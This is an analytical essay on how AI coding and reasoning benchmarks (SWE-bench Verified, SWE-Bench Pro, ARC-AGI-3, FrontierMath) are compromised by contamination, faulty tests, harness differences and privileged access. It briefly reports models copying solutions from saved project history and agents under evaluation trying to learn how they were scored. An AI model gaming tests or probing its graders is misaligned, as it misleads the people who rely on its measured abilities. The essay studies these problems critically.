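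The audit could not reveal the opposite fault, tests that accept bad solutions, because models pass those tests. *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that the projects' maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the solutions that passed the tests, even after an adjustment for inconsistency in their decisions. METR does not treat this as a limit on what the agents can do, because they had no chance to respond to criticism, as a human programmer would. But a Verified score of 60% did not mean that a model could produce acceptable fixes for 60% of such issues.

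OpenAI also looked for contamination by having GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about each task. GPT-5 had each task's description, tests and reference fix, and could change its approach over 15 turns. A separate model checked that GPT-5 had not given the answer away.

All three models could reproduce reference fixes or exact task text for some problems. GPT-5.2 was given a fragment of one description and produced the exact condition that the original programmer had added. Gemini wrote out the description and fix of another task from its identification number alone. Claude named the file and function that a third fix had changed and quoted a comment from that code word for word. This is weaker evidence, because the comment was in the old code, which every model receives when it takes the test. OpenAI gives one example for each model and does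 not say how many of the 500 problems each could recall.

### What `edit_only` adds to the score

OpenAI first suspected contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that its staff had judged almost impossible. One came from Django, a toolkit for building websites. The issue asks for a way to stop a certain type of web form from creating new database records. Django's programmers did this by adding a parameter called `edit_only`. The hidden tests use that name, although the issue description does not require it, so a programmer who called the parameter `allow_new` could solve the problem and still fail the tests.

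GPT-5.2 used the right parameter name. Its written reasoning referred to an "`edit_only` parameter maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2", which are Django version numbers. The reasoning also identified the model's copy of the code as dating from the development of version 4.1 and concluded that the parameter was still missing. GPT-5.2 then added it because "hidden tests will check new behavior". OpenAI traces this information to Django's release notes, which publicly list each version's changes.

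Deleting copies of SWE-bench from the training data would not have prevented this. The release notes are ordinary documentation, and a developer who wants a model to write good Django code has good reason to include them. For this task, they also contain the part of the answer that the description leaves out.

On GSM8K, the strongest models were probably good enough at arithmetic not to need remembered answers. Skill helps much less with a faulty SWE-bench test. A better programmer is no more likely to guess the name `edit_only`, so a model that remembers it gains a point that other models cannot earn by programming well.

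This matters most near the top of the scale, where the leading models already solve nearly all the fair problems. Suppose model A solves 95% of the 418 problems without known faults and model B solves 92%. A remembers nothing about the other 82 and fails them all, while B remembers enough to solve 31 of them:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Solved, of 418 problems without known faults | 397 | 385 |
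| Solved, of 82 faulty problems | 0 | 31 |
| Score on all 500 | 79.4% | 83.2% |

B leads by almost four points, although A is the better programmer. Thirty-one problems are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the whole industry's gain in the six months before the audit. Memory could have produced a gain of that size without any improvement in programming. This does not prove that it did, because OpenAI shows the model's reasoning for only one of the 31 tasks, and earlier models may have solved some of them too.

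An experiment on a later benchmark shows how much unstated details can raise scores. Deng, Da and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Bench Pro*, gave models either the problem description alone or the description plus a list of the names and behaviour that the tests expected. The list raised GPT-5's score from 8.4% to 25.9% and Claude Opus 4.1's from 8.2% to 22.7%. Some of the improvement probably came from clearer instructions in general, but a model that remembered the same details from training would have much the same advantage over one that did not.

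### SWE-Bench Pro

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores and recommended that other developers report SWE-Bench Pro scores instead. Scale AI, the company behind GSM1k, had released SWE-Bench Pro in September 2025. Its tasks are larger, with reference fixes that average 107 lines across four files, while 161 of the 500 Verified problems need a change of only one or two lines.

Deng and colleagues tried to limit contamination through both licences and secrecy:

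| Set | Problems | Source of the code | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 731 | 11 open-source projects | Anyone can download it |
| Held-out | 858 | 12 other open-source projects | Private, for later checks on overfitting |
| Commercial | 276 | 18 private projects bought from start-ups | Private, but Scale publishes scores |

The open-source projects all have copyleft licences, which generally require anyone who distributes software built on the code to share their own code on the same terms. Deng and colleagues expected AI companies to leave such code out of their training data for legal reasons. But the code is still on the public web, and outsiders cannot check what a company has used. When OpenAI ran its memory test on Pro, it found fewer and milder cases than on Verified, and no model reproduced a complete fix. This may be because of the licences, or because people have discussed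 these projects less.

The private sets offer better protection, but their results are hard to interpret. On *SWE-Bench Pro*, the benchmark's official page from Scale Labs, Claude Opus 4.1 scores 22.7% on the public set and 17.8% on the commercial set, while GPT-5 scores 23.1% and 14.9%. Contamination of the public set could cause these drops, but so could harder code in the start-ups' projects. The held-out set would better separate the two explanations because its projects resemble the public ones, but Scale does not plan to publish results for it on the public leaderboards.

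Companies also began advertising their scores on Pro's public set. Hyrax (2026), a software vendor's blog, lists Anthropic's 77.8% for Claude Mythos Preview and Z.AI's claim to first place for GLM-5.1. The best reported score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, but changes in the test conditions exaggerate the improvement. GPT-5 scored 23.3% with a limit of 50 steps and two dollars per task. At a higher reasoning setting, it scored 25.9% under those limits and 41.8% under looser ones. The 80.3% was for Claude Fable 5 and came from its maker, which used its own harness, according to Wombatech's *SWE-bench Pro*. On Scale's own leaderboard, the best score in late October 2026 was 61.5%.

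### The audit of July 2026

Criticism of Pro began the day after OpenAI recommended it. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a check, made with Claude's help, of 100 randomly chosen tasks. The most common fault was that tests barely checked the requested feature. In one task, the model must let people register with an invitation and no email address, but both tests supply an email address. Another set of tests requires a wrong answer because the original project had made its "is not one of" operator behave like "is one of", and the tests Scale collected preserve the mistake. A commenter who had checked the whole set of tasks estimated that 15% to 24% were unsolvable, and had reported this to the benchmark's makers without getting a reply.

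In mid-June the analysis firm Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro from its index of coding agents. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that it did so because some models had found the correct solution in the project's saved history and copied it. Those models did not need to remember the solution, because it was in the files they received for the test.

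OpenAI published its own audit on July 8. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents investigated each flagged task, and a researcher, making the final decision on each, judged 200 to be broken, or 27.4% of the public set. In a separate review, five engineers examined each flagged task and found 249 to be broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation of Pro.

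Scale's list of requirements did not solve the problem of hidden details. In one task, the description specifies a single space but the hidden test requires two, so a model that follows the instructions fails.

The audit's figures also suggest that the top score included points from unfair tasks. The engineers judged that tests were mainly too lenient in 9.4% of the benchmark, which leaves about 25% with unfair tests or misleading descriptions. A model that solved everything else would score about 75%, or about 77% by the agents' figures, yet the best reported score was 80.3%. The top model must therefore have passed some tasks that the reviewers considered unfair, whether through lucky guesses, memory or copied solutions, which can't be distinguished from the scores alone.

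Scale responded to the February audit but apparently not to the July one. Sawers (2026), *OpenAI moves beyond SWE-bench Verified as coding benchmarks saturate*, reports that Scale's head of research, Bing Liu, agreed with OpenAI's criticisms of Verified and called them "core motivations behind building SWE-Bench Pro". In late October, Scale Labs still listed "Non-Contamination by Design" among SWE-Bench Pro's principles and did not mention the July audit.

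Yu Su of Ohio State University told Sawers that every benchmark has a shelf life, which reflects the field's progress. Progress explains saturation, but it doesn't explain SWE-bench Pro's contradictory instructions and wrong tests, which were present when Scale released it.

### A competitor as examiner

OpenAI sells coding models, and both audits discredited a benchmark on which its rivals were doing well. In February, The Decoder saw a possible strategic motive, because contamination can inflate competitors' scores, especially those of open-source models. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released Grok 4.5 on the day of the July audit. According to Sina's *双标?! 刚被 Grok4.5 反超，OpenAI 立刻推翻自己曾经主推的 AI 编码基准* (2026), a Chinese news report, Grok had just overtaken GPT-5.5 on Pro, and users went further than The Decoder, accusing OpenAI of changing the exam because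 it could not bear to lose. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* adds that OpenAI released its next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, a day after the audit.

Grok's release is unlikely to have prompted the audit, because five engineers each reviewed 286 tasks, and those 1,430 reviews must have taken far longer than a day. OpenAI could still have chosen the publication date with Grok in mind. But OpenAI was already behind on Pro, since Claude Opus 4.8 scored higher than Grok 4.5, according to DataNorth's *xAI releases Grok 4.5*.

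OpenAI did, more generally, stand to benefit from Pro's disappearance. In Artificial Analysis's index, GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's coding tool Codex scored 31 on Pro and between 64 and 84 on the other tests. The Decoder reports that when Artificial Analysis replaced Pro with another benchmark, this combination's overall score rose from 65 to 76, passing Claude Code with Opus 4.8, at 73. But the main finding does not depend on OpenAI's word, because Artificial Analysis made the change on its own about three weeks before OpenAI's audit, and the forum post had reported serious faults in Pro while OpenAI was recommending it.

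The details deserve more suspicion, especially how OpenAI chose which problems to examine. In February it audited the problems that its own o3 often failed, so removing the faulty ones would raise o3's score almost automatically. Suppose o3 and a rival each solve 350 of the 500 Verified problems, but o3 solves only 10 of the 82 faulty ones and the rival solves 30. Without those 82, o3 scores 81.3% and the rival 76.6%. That might be a fair correction if the rival had remembered the hidden details, but it might also penalise the rival for guessing well what a project's programmers would want. A random sample of problems, like the one in the forum post, avoids this bias.

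After July, OpenAI named no replacement and asked for new benchmarks written by experienced developers. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) fits that description, since maintainers of open-source projects supplied the criteria for whether they would accept a piece of code. But Cognition sells Devin, so the benchmark again comes from a company whose products compete on it. The published results do not obviously favour Cognition. Its model SWE-2 fell from 50.0% on the previous version to 23.9%, behind five rivals, while Claude Opus 5.5 fell only from 54.6% to 45.5%. The new tasks are harder, so the larger drop does not show that SWE-2 had overfitted to the old version.

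### Ganhotra's audit trail

Ganhotra's article, which *Communications of the ACM* accepted for publication in November 2026, proposes a rule: "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Whoever publishes a score should also publish:

- how people reviewed the benchmark and what they removed
- which unstated details the tests require
- what the makers did to limit leaks
- how much uncertainty remains
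- a second score on the cleaner part of the benchmark, if there is one.

Developers already disclose a little of this. The GPT-5.5 launch page in April 2026 noted beside its Pro score that laboratories had seen evidence of memorisation, and Anthropic's launch of Claude Opus 4.7 had a similar footnote. Ganhotra objects that the developers kept advertising the scores. Buyers cannot tell from a footnote whether memorisation added half a point or ten, but a second score on clean problems would give them a rough idea.

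OpenAI met part of this standard in 2024, when it released the reviewers' labels for every task. In 2026 it published its conclusions about Verified and Pro but not the labels for each task, so nobody else can recalculate the scores without the broken tasks and see whether the ranking changes. That recalculation would also be the best answer to the accusation of self-interest.

Ganhotra wants the rule to cover companies' internal benchmarks too, where outsiders can check even less. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reports that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on a test called Expert-SWE, against 68.5% for GPT-5.4, and gives no results for other companies' models. According to Ganhotra, it also does not disclose what the test contains or how anyone checked it.

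An audit trail could contaminate a benchmark. A public list showing that the Django task requires `edit_only` would give the missing detail to any model later trained on it. This does not matter for a benchmark that developers have stopped using. For one still in use, the makers could add the necessary details to the task descriptions, so that every model gets them, and publish faults only for tasks they have removed.

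## ARC-AGI and FrontierMath: what a secret test set does and does not prevent

SWE-bench's tasks came from public code, so models could learn the fixes from ordinary web pages. An organiser can avoid this by writing new questions and keeping them secret. ARC-AGI, which uses abstract puzzles, and FrontierMath, which uses research-level mathematics problems, both do this, and OpenAI has cited results on both when launching models. Secrecy kept the answers off the web, but developers could still prepare models for ARC-AGI's puzzle format, and one developer had paid for the FrontierMath problems and could read them.

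### Who sees the ARC-AGI tasks

François Chollet published the first ARC-AGI in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the test-taker must work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second. Every puzzle has its own rule, so remembering one answer does not help with the next. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that Chollet and Mike Knoop founded in 2024, now runs the series. It released harder puzzles as ARC-AGI-2 in 2025 and switched to small computer games for ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. The games have no instructions, so players must discover what the controls do and how to win.

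The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) divides the games into three sets:

| Set | Games | Who sees them | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 25 | Anyone | Demonstration |
| Semi-private | 55 | ARC Prize, and developers' servers during a test | Official scores of commercial models |
| Fully private | 55 | ARC Prize and a few partners | Final ranking of the annual competition |

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic do not give ARC Prize their best models, so to test one, ARC Prize has to send every game state to the company's servers, where somebody could store it and later train on it. ARC Prize requires the companies to agree to keep no data, and it leaves web search off because a search could reveal a task. It acknowledges that some tasks may still leak over time, so it calls this set semi-private.

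The fully private set never leaves the organisers' control. Contestants submit programs that run on Kaggle without internet access, and the final ranking comes from a set that nobody could query, as in other Kaggle contests. But an entry must fit on the contest's hardware. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes shrinking an open model with 176 billion parameters until it could play the games on one graphics card within nine hours. The strongest commercial models therefore have no score on the most secure set.

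ARC Prize looks for leaks by comparing scores on the public and semi-private sets, and treats a narrowing gap as a warning. This makes sense if the public games are easier, because models would then score lower on the semi-private set and a leak would raise that score. The ARC-AGI-3 paper describes the public games as easier, but the current testing policy describes them as harder. If the policy is right, a leak would widen the gap. GPT-5.6 Sol officially scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones, which fits the paper better, but one model's results are not enough to show which description is right.

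### Practising for a secret test

A developer can prepare for a secret test without seeing any of it. The ARC-AGI-3 paper describes how this could work for the older puzzles:

1. The developer asks a model to invent new puzzles in the ARC format.
2. The model tries to solve them, and a program checks its answers.
3. The developer trains the model on the reasoning that led to correct answers.
4. The improved model repeats the process, for millions of puzzles if necessary.

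After enough rounds, most private puzzles will resemble something the model has practised. In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) say they believe this kind of overfitting has already affected ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. Their evidence comes from a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The prompt presented the puzzles as grids of numbers and did not mention ARC-AGI or colours, yet the model's reasoning referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", the correct ARC colours for those numbers.

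This shows that Gemini had learned the format, which has been public since 2019, but not that a private puzzle leaked or that Google trained for the test on purpose. Chollet and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the overfitting was accidental or how much it raised scores.

ARC Prize also publishes training puzzles so that test-takers can learn the basic concepts, such as objects and symmetry. According to a statement by Chollet quoted in Willison (2024), OpenAI had trained o3 on the public ARC-AGI-1 set before the model scored 75.7% on the semi-private set. As with GSM8K, training on similar puzzles makes the score a weaker guide to performance on unfamiliar tasks.

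ARC-AGI-3's designers tried to make practice less useful. They published only 25 games and gave the private ones mostly different mechanics. They also checked whether one program could solve two games and still be at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. If it could, the games were probably too similar.

ARC Prize never reports public scores on its official leaderboard, and it released a program that gets 100% on the public games by replaying human moves. It also hired researchers to write harnesses for three public games, then tested them on the whole public set. On two games outside those three, one harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1% on a version of one game and left it at 0.0% on the other. This example shows that success with such harnesses sometimes carries over to unseen games, although ARC Prize concludes that it does not.

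None of these measures stops a developer from generating thousands of similar games for training. To discourage this, ARC Prize relies partly on commercial pressure. It normally accepts commercial models only from companies with monthly revenue above $10 million, on the theory that paying customers push them towards general ability. But the same pressure can also encourage companies to train for the benchmark, because a record on a famous benchmark helps attract customers.

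### One model, 70.3% and 100%

ARC-AGI-3 rewards players who learn a game in few moves. If a strong human tester needed h moves to finish a level and the model needed a, then

level score = min(1.15, h/a)².

An unfinished level scores zero, later levels count for more, and no game can score above 100%. A model that takes twice as many moves as the human baseline gets 25% for the level. A model could score 70.3% overall by finishing every level with about 19% more moves than the baseline, or by matching the baseline on most games and failing the rest. Memory matters a great deal under this rule, because a model that doesn't retain what a button does has to use extra moves to rediscover it.

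OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) attributes GPT-5.6 Sol's poor results to the official harness. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and deleted the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI instead kept the reasoning and summarised old messages, a method it calls compaction. With both changes, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text.

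OpenAI argued that testers should use the same settings as ChatGPT and its coding tool. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that it does not use company-specific settings for its official scores, to keep comparisons fair.

By September, ARC Prize was reporting both kinds of score. Its standard harness gives every model the same simple interface and lets it carry forward only the notes it writes. An adapted harness uses memory features that the model's developer designed. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives a best score of 62.7% on the standard harness and 99.9% on the adapted one. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, advertised that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score". ARC Prize published both figures the same day, as The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out.

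The later models show the same pattern. The figures below come from ARC Prize's *Results* and from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, a news report on the year's competition:

| Model | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Zvi Mowshowitz's November 2026 review of Fable 5.2 gives its standard score as 79%, not 81.2%. The difference may arise because ARC Prize often tests a model at several reasoning levels. Its results table does not list the harness used for Fable's 97.7%, but the other two models' scores in that table come from adapted harnesses, so Fable's probably does too.

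The adapted score is a fair measure of a product. Unlike a harness with hand-written strategies, keeping a model's reasoning gives it no information about a game's rules, and customers get the same feature when they use the model for other work. The 100% is the relevant score for a company that wants to know what GPT-6.2 Astra can do with its normal memory.

That score is a poor basis for comparing developers. Each company designs its own memory features, so a difference between two adapted scores may come from those features or from the models. The adapted scores are also so high that they hardly separate the models. Fable fell short of 100% by little more than the value of one game out of 55. Across all six reasoning levels, GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% to 99.9% on the adapted harness, but 17.5% to 62.7% on the standard one.

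The standard harness is the same for every model but does not suit them all equally. OpenAI trains its models to rely on private reasoning that stays available, so a harness that deletes that reasoning puts them at a disadvantage against a model that writes better notes. Fable leads Astra by about ten points on the standard harness and trails it by two on the adapted one. Which model should rank higher depends on whether the benchmark should measure note-taking.

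OpenAI's official score on the standard harness rose from 7.8% in July to 62.7% in September, a large improvement. Comparing the July score with the 99.9% from the adapted harness is misleading because it makes the improvement look much larger.

### Who could see the FrontierMath problems

AI laboratories are among ARC Prize's donors, but its policy gives sponsors no access to the semi-private or private tasks. Epoch AI, the research organisation that developed FrontierMath, had a very different arrangement with OpenAI.

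Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath in November 2024 as a collection of original, unpublished problems by professional mathematicians. The best models solved fewer than 2% of them. On December 20, OpenAI announced that o3 had solved about 25%. Epoch AI disclosed only after this announcement, in a new version of its paper, that OpenAI had supported the benchmark. Some of the mathematicians who had written problems did not know about OpenAI's support.

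Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI wrote in January 2025 that the contract had prevented disclosure until around o3's launch, and that Epoch AI should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. In a statement later that month, Epoch AI said that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems and had access to them and their solutions. OpenAI had verbally agreed with Epoch AI not to train on this material.

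OpenAI denied that the access had affected o3. Nat McAleese, one of its researchers, wrote that the company had downloaded the problems long after it had fixed the training data, and had looked at o3's results only after choosing the version to announce. If so, the problems influenced neither the model's parameters nor the choice of model, and the score met the condition for a sound test. But outsiders could not verify this, and the assurance covered only o3. A developer that keeps the problems can also use them to choose between later models without breaking a promise not to train on them.

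Epoch AI then prepared a holdout set of about 50 problems. OpenAI would receive the questions, which its models have to read, but not the solutions. If its models scored much lower on these problems than on the others, that would suggest that access had helped.

With only 50 problems, this check can detect only a large effect. If a model solves about half the problems, the 95% margin of error for the difference between the 50 held-out problems and 250 others is about 15 percentage points. The held-out problems may also be easier or harder than the rest, unless Epoch AI chose them at random.

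Epoch AI tested o3 itself after the model's public release in April 2025 and got a score of about 10%. The lower score does not show that the original 25% came from privileged access. Epoch AI noted that OpenAI may have used more computation or a stronger harness, and that the two tests used different selections of problems. The released model also differed from the version OpenAI announced in December 2024.

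By September 2026, the advantage could no longer have mattered much for the top scores. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on a new version of Tier 4, FrontierMath's hardest level. If this score covers the whole tier and a fifth of the problems are held out, Astra solved at least 90% of the held-out problems, even if all its failures were among them.

### Four private benchmarks out of sixty

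If contamination were the main reason benchmarks stop being useful, those with private test data should last longer. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (ICML 2026), Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues tested this on 60 text benchmarks. They started with 190 benchmarks from 61 reports by major developers, added widely cited ones, and kept those with clear rules and recent scores. A team of 23 researchers then recorded each benchmark's properties, such as its age and whether its test data were public.

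Their saturation index compares the best score, s₁, with the fifth best, s₅:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE, index = exp(−R²),

where SE is the standard error of the difference. The index is close to 1 when the top five models are too close to separate and close to 0 when the gap is large. By this measure, nearly half of the benchmarks showed saturation.

The researchers calculated SE as if a benchmark with n questions had only √n, to keep a few very large benchmarks from dominating the results. On a benchmark with 10,000 questions and top scores of 90% and 88%, this gives an index of 0.82, which counts as high saturation. With the real number of questions, the index would be practically zero, because a two-point difference on 10,000 questions is much larger than chance would usually produce. Using the real number for all 60 benchmarks left their order much the same, but only 18.3% of them stayed in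 the same saturation category. The study is therefore better evidence about which benchmarks are more saturated than about how many are saturated.

Akhtar and colleagues found that keeping test data private made little difference to whether a benchmark became saturated. Older benchmarks were more likely to be saturated, and those compiled by experts were less likely to be. But only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. If each of those four had the same 48% chance of saturation as the rest, then all four or none of them would be saturated about one time in eight by chance alone. A simple count of saturated benchmarks therefore could not have given clear evidence of a difference.

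Private benchmarks may also saturate because models improve. Secrecy is meant to stop false progress, and a model that has really learned the task will still reach the top of a private benchmark. On ARC-AGI-3, the best score on unseen games rose from under 1% in March 2026 to 100% in November. The adapted harness accounts for part of that rise, and practice on similar games may too, but leaked answers are unlikely to explain most of it.

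### Private questions with a public design

In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues propose keeping only part of a benchmark secret. Organisers would hide its content, such as the questions and answer keys, to prevent gaming. They would publish its design, meaning the ability it is supposed to measure and the evidence that it does, to let outsiders judge what a score means.

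The argument for hiding content draws on economics. Employees who know exactly how their company will calculate bonuses can concentrate on whatever pays best, but if they know only that it will use one of two sets of weights, they have to do reasonably well under both. Truong and colleagues apply this reasoning to AI developers, though they note that the results depend on the assumptions. In some economic models, openness works better because people respond to clear criteria by really improving.

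They argue for a public design because an organisation that runs a secret benchmark and also sells services to developers could shape the test to suit its customers without anyone outside noticing. They point to the SAT, the American college admission test. The College Board guards the questions but publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict college grades. They also cite face recognition tests by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which keeps its test data secret and publishes detailed results.

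AI benchmarks need stricter secrecy than school tests because a developer's servers can store every question, while few students can remember a whole exam paper. Organisers may also have to guard a test against the models, since METR reported in August 2026 that AI agents under evaluation had tried to find out how they were being scored.

ARC-AGI already comes close to the proposal. ARC Prize publishes its scoring formula, testing code and policy, and three outside academics review its methods. But the public design also lets developers generate practice material. Hiding the format as well would prevent this, but buyers would have little idea what the score meant. FrontierMath raises a different issue, because its problems were hidden from the public but not from OpenAI. A useful public design would have to include who paid for the questions, who owns them and who has seen the answers.

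Secret questions are also harder to check for mistakes. Outsiders found contradictory instructions and wrong tests in SWE-Bench Pro because they could read its public tasks. If a private benchmark contained the same faults, only its owner could find them. The owner could let independent auditors inspect the questions under a confidentiality agreement, or publish a random sample of old questions each time it replaces the test.

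### Seventeen points apart on real work

Another way to test a benchmark is to compare its scores with how well models do ordinary work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own research and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% against that standard, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores.

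OpenAI may have tuned its model to the benchmarks, but the result has other plausible explanations. Epoch AI's tasks require skills that many benchmarks barely test, such as picking out the key finding in a set of results or going beyond a first attempt. Two models can be equally good at problems with one right answer and differ widely at this kind of work. An index that combines many benchmarks can also hide differences, because one model's strength in mathematics may offset another's in writing. The grades also reflect one organisation's idea of good work, so a law firm or a hospital might rank the two models differently.

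New questions like those in the index would help separate these explanations, as GSM1k did for GSM8K. A buyer who needs research assistance has reason to prefer Fable however the models scored on them. But the result would count against OpenAI's benchmark scores only if Astra did worse on the new questions and Fable did not.
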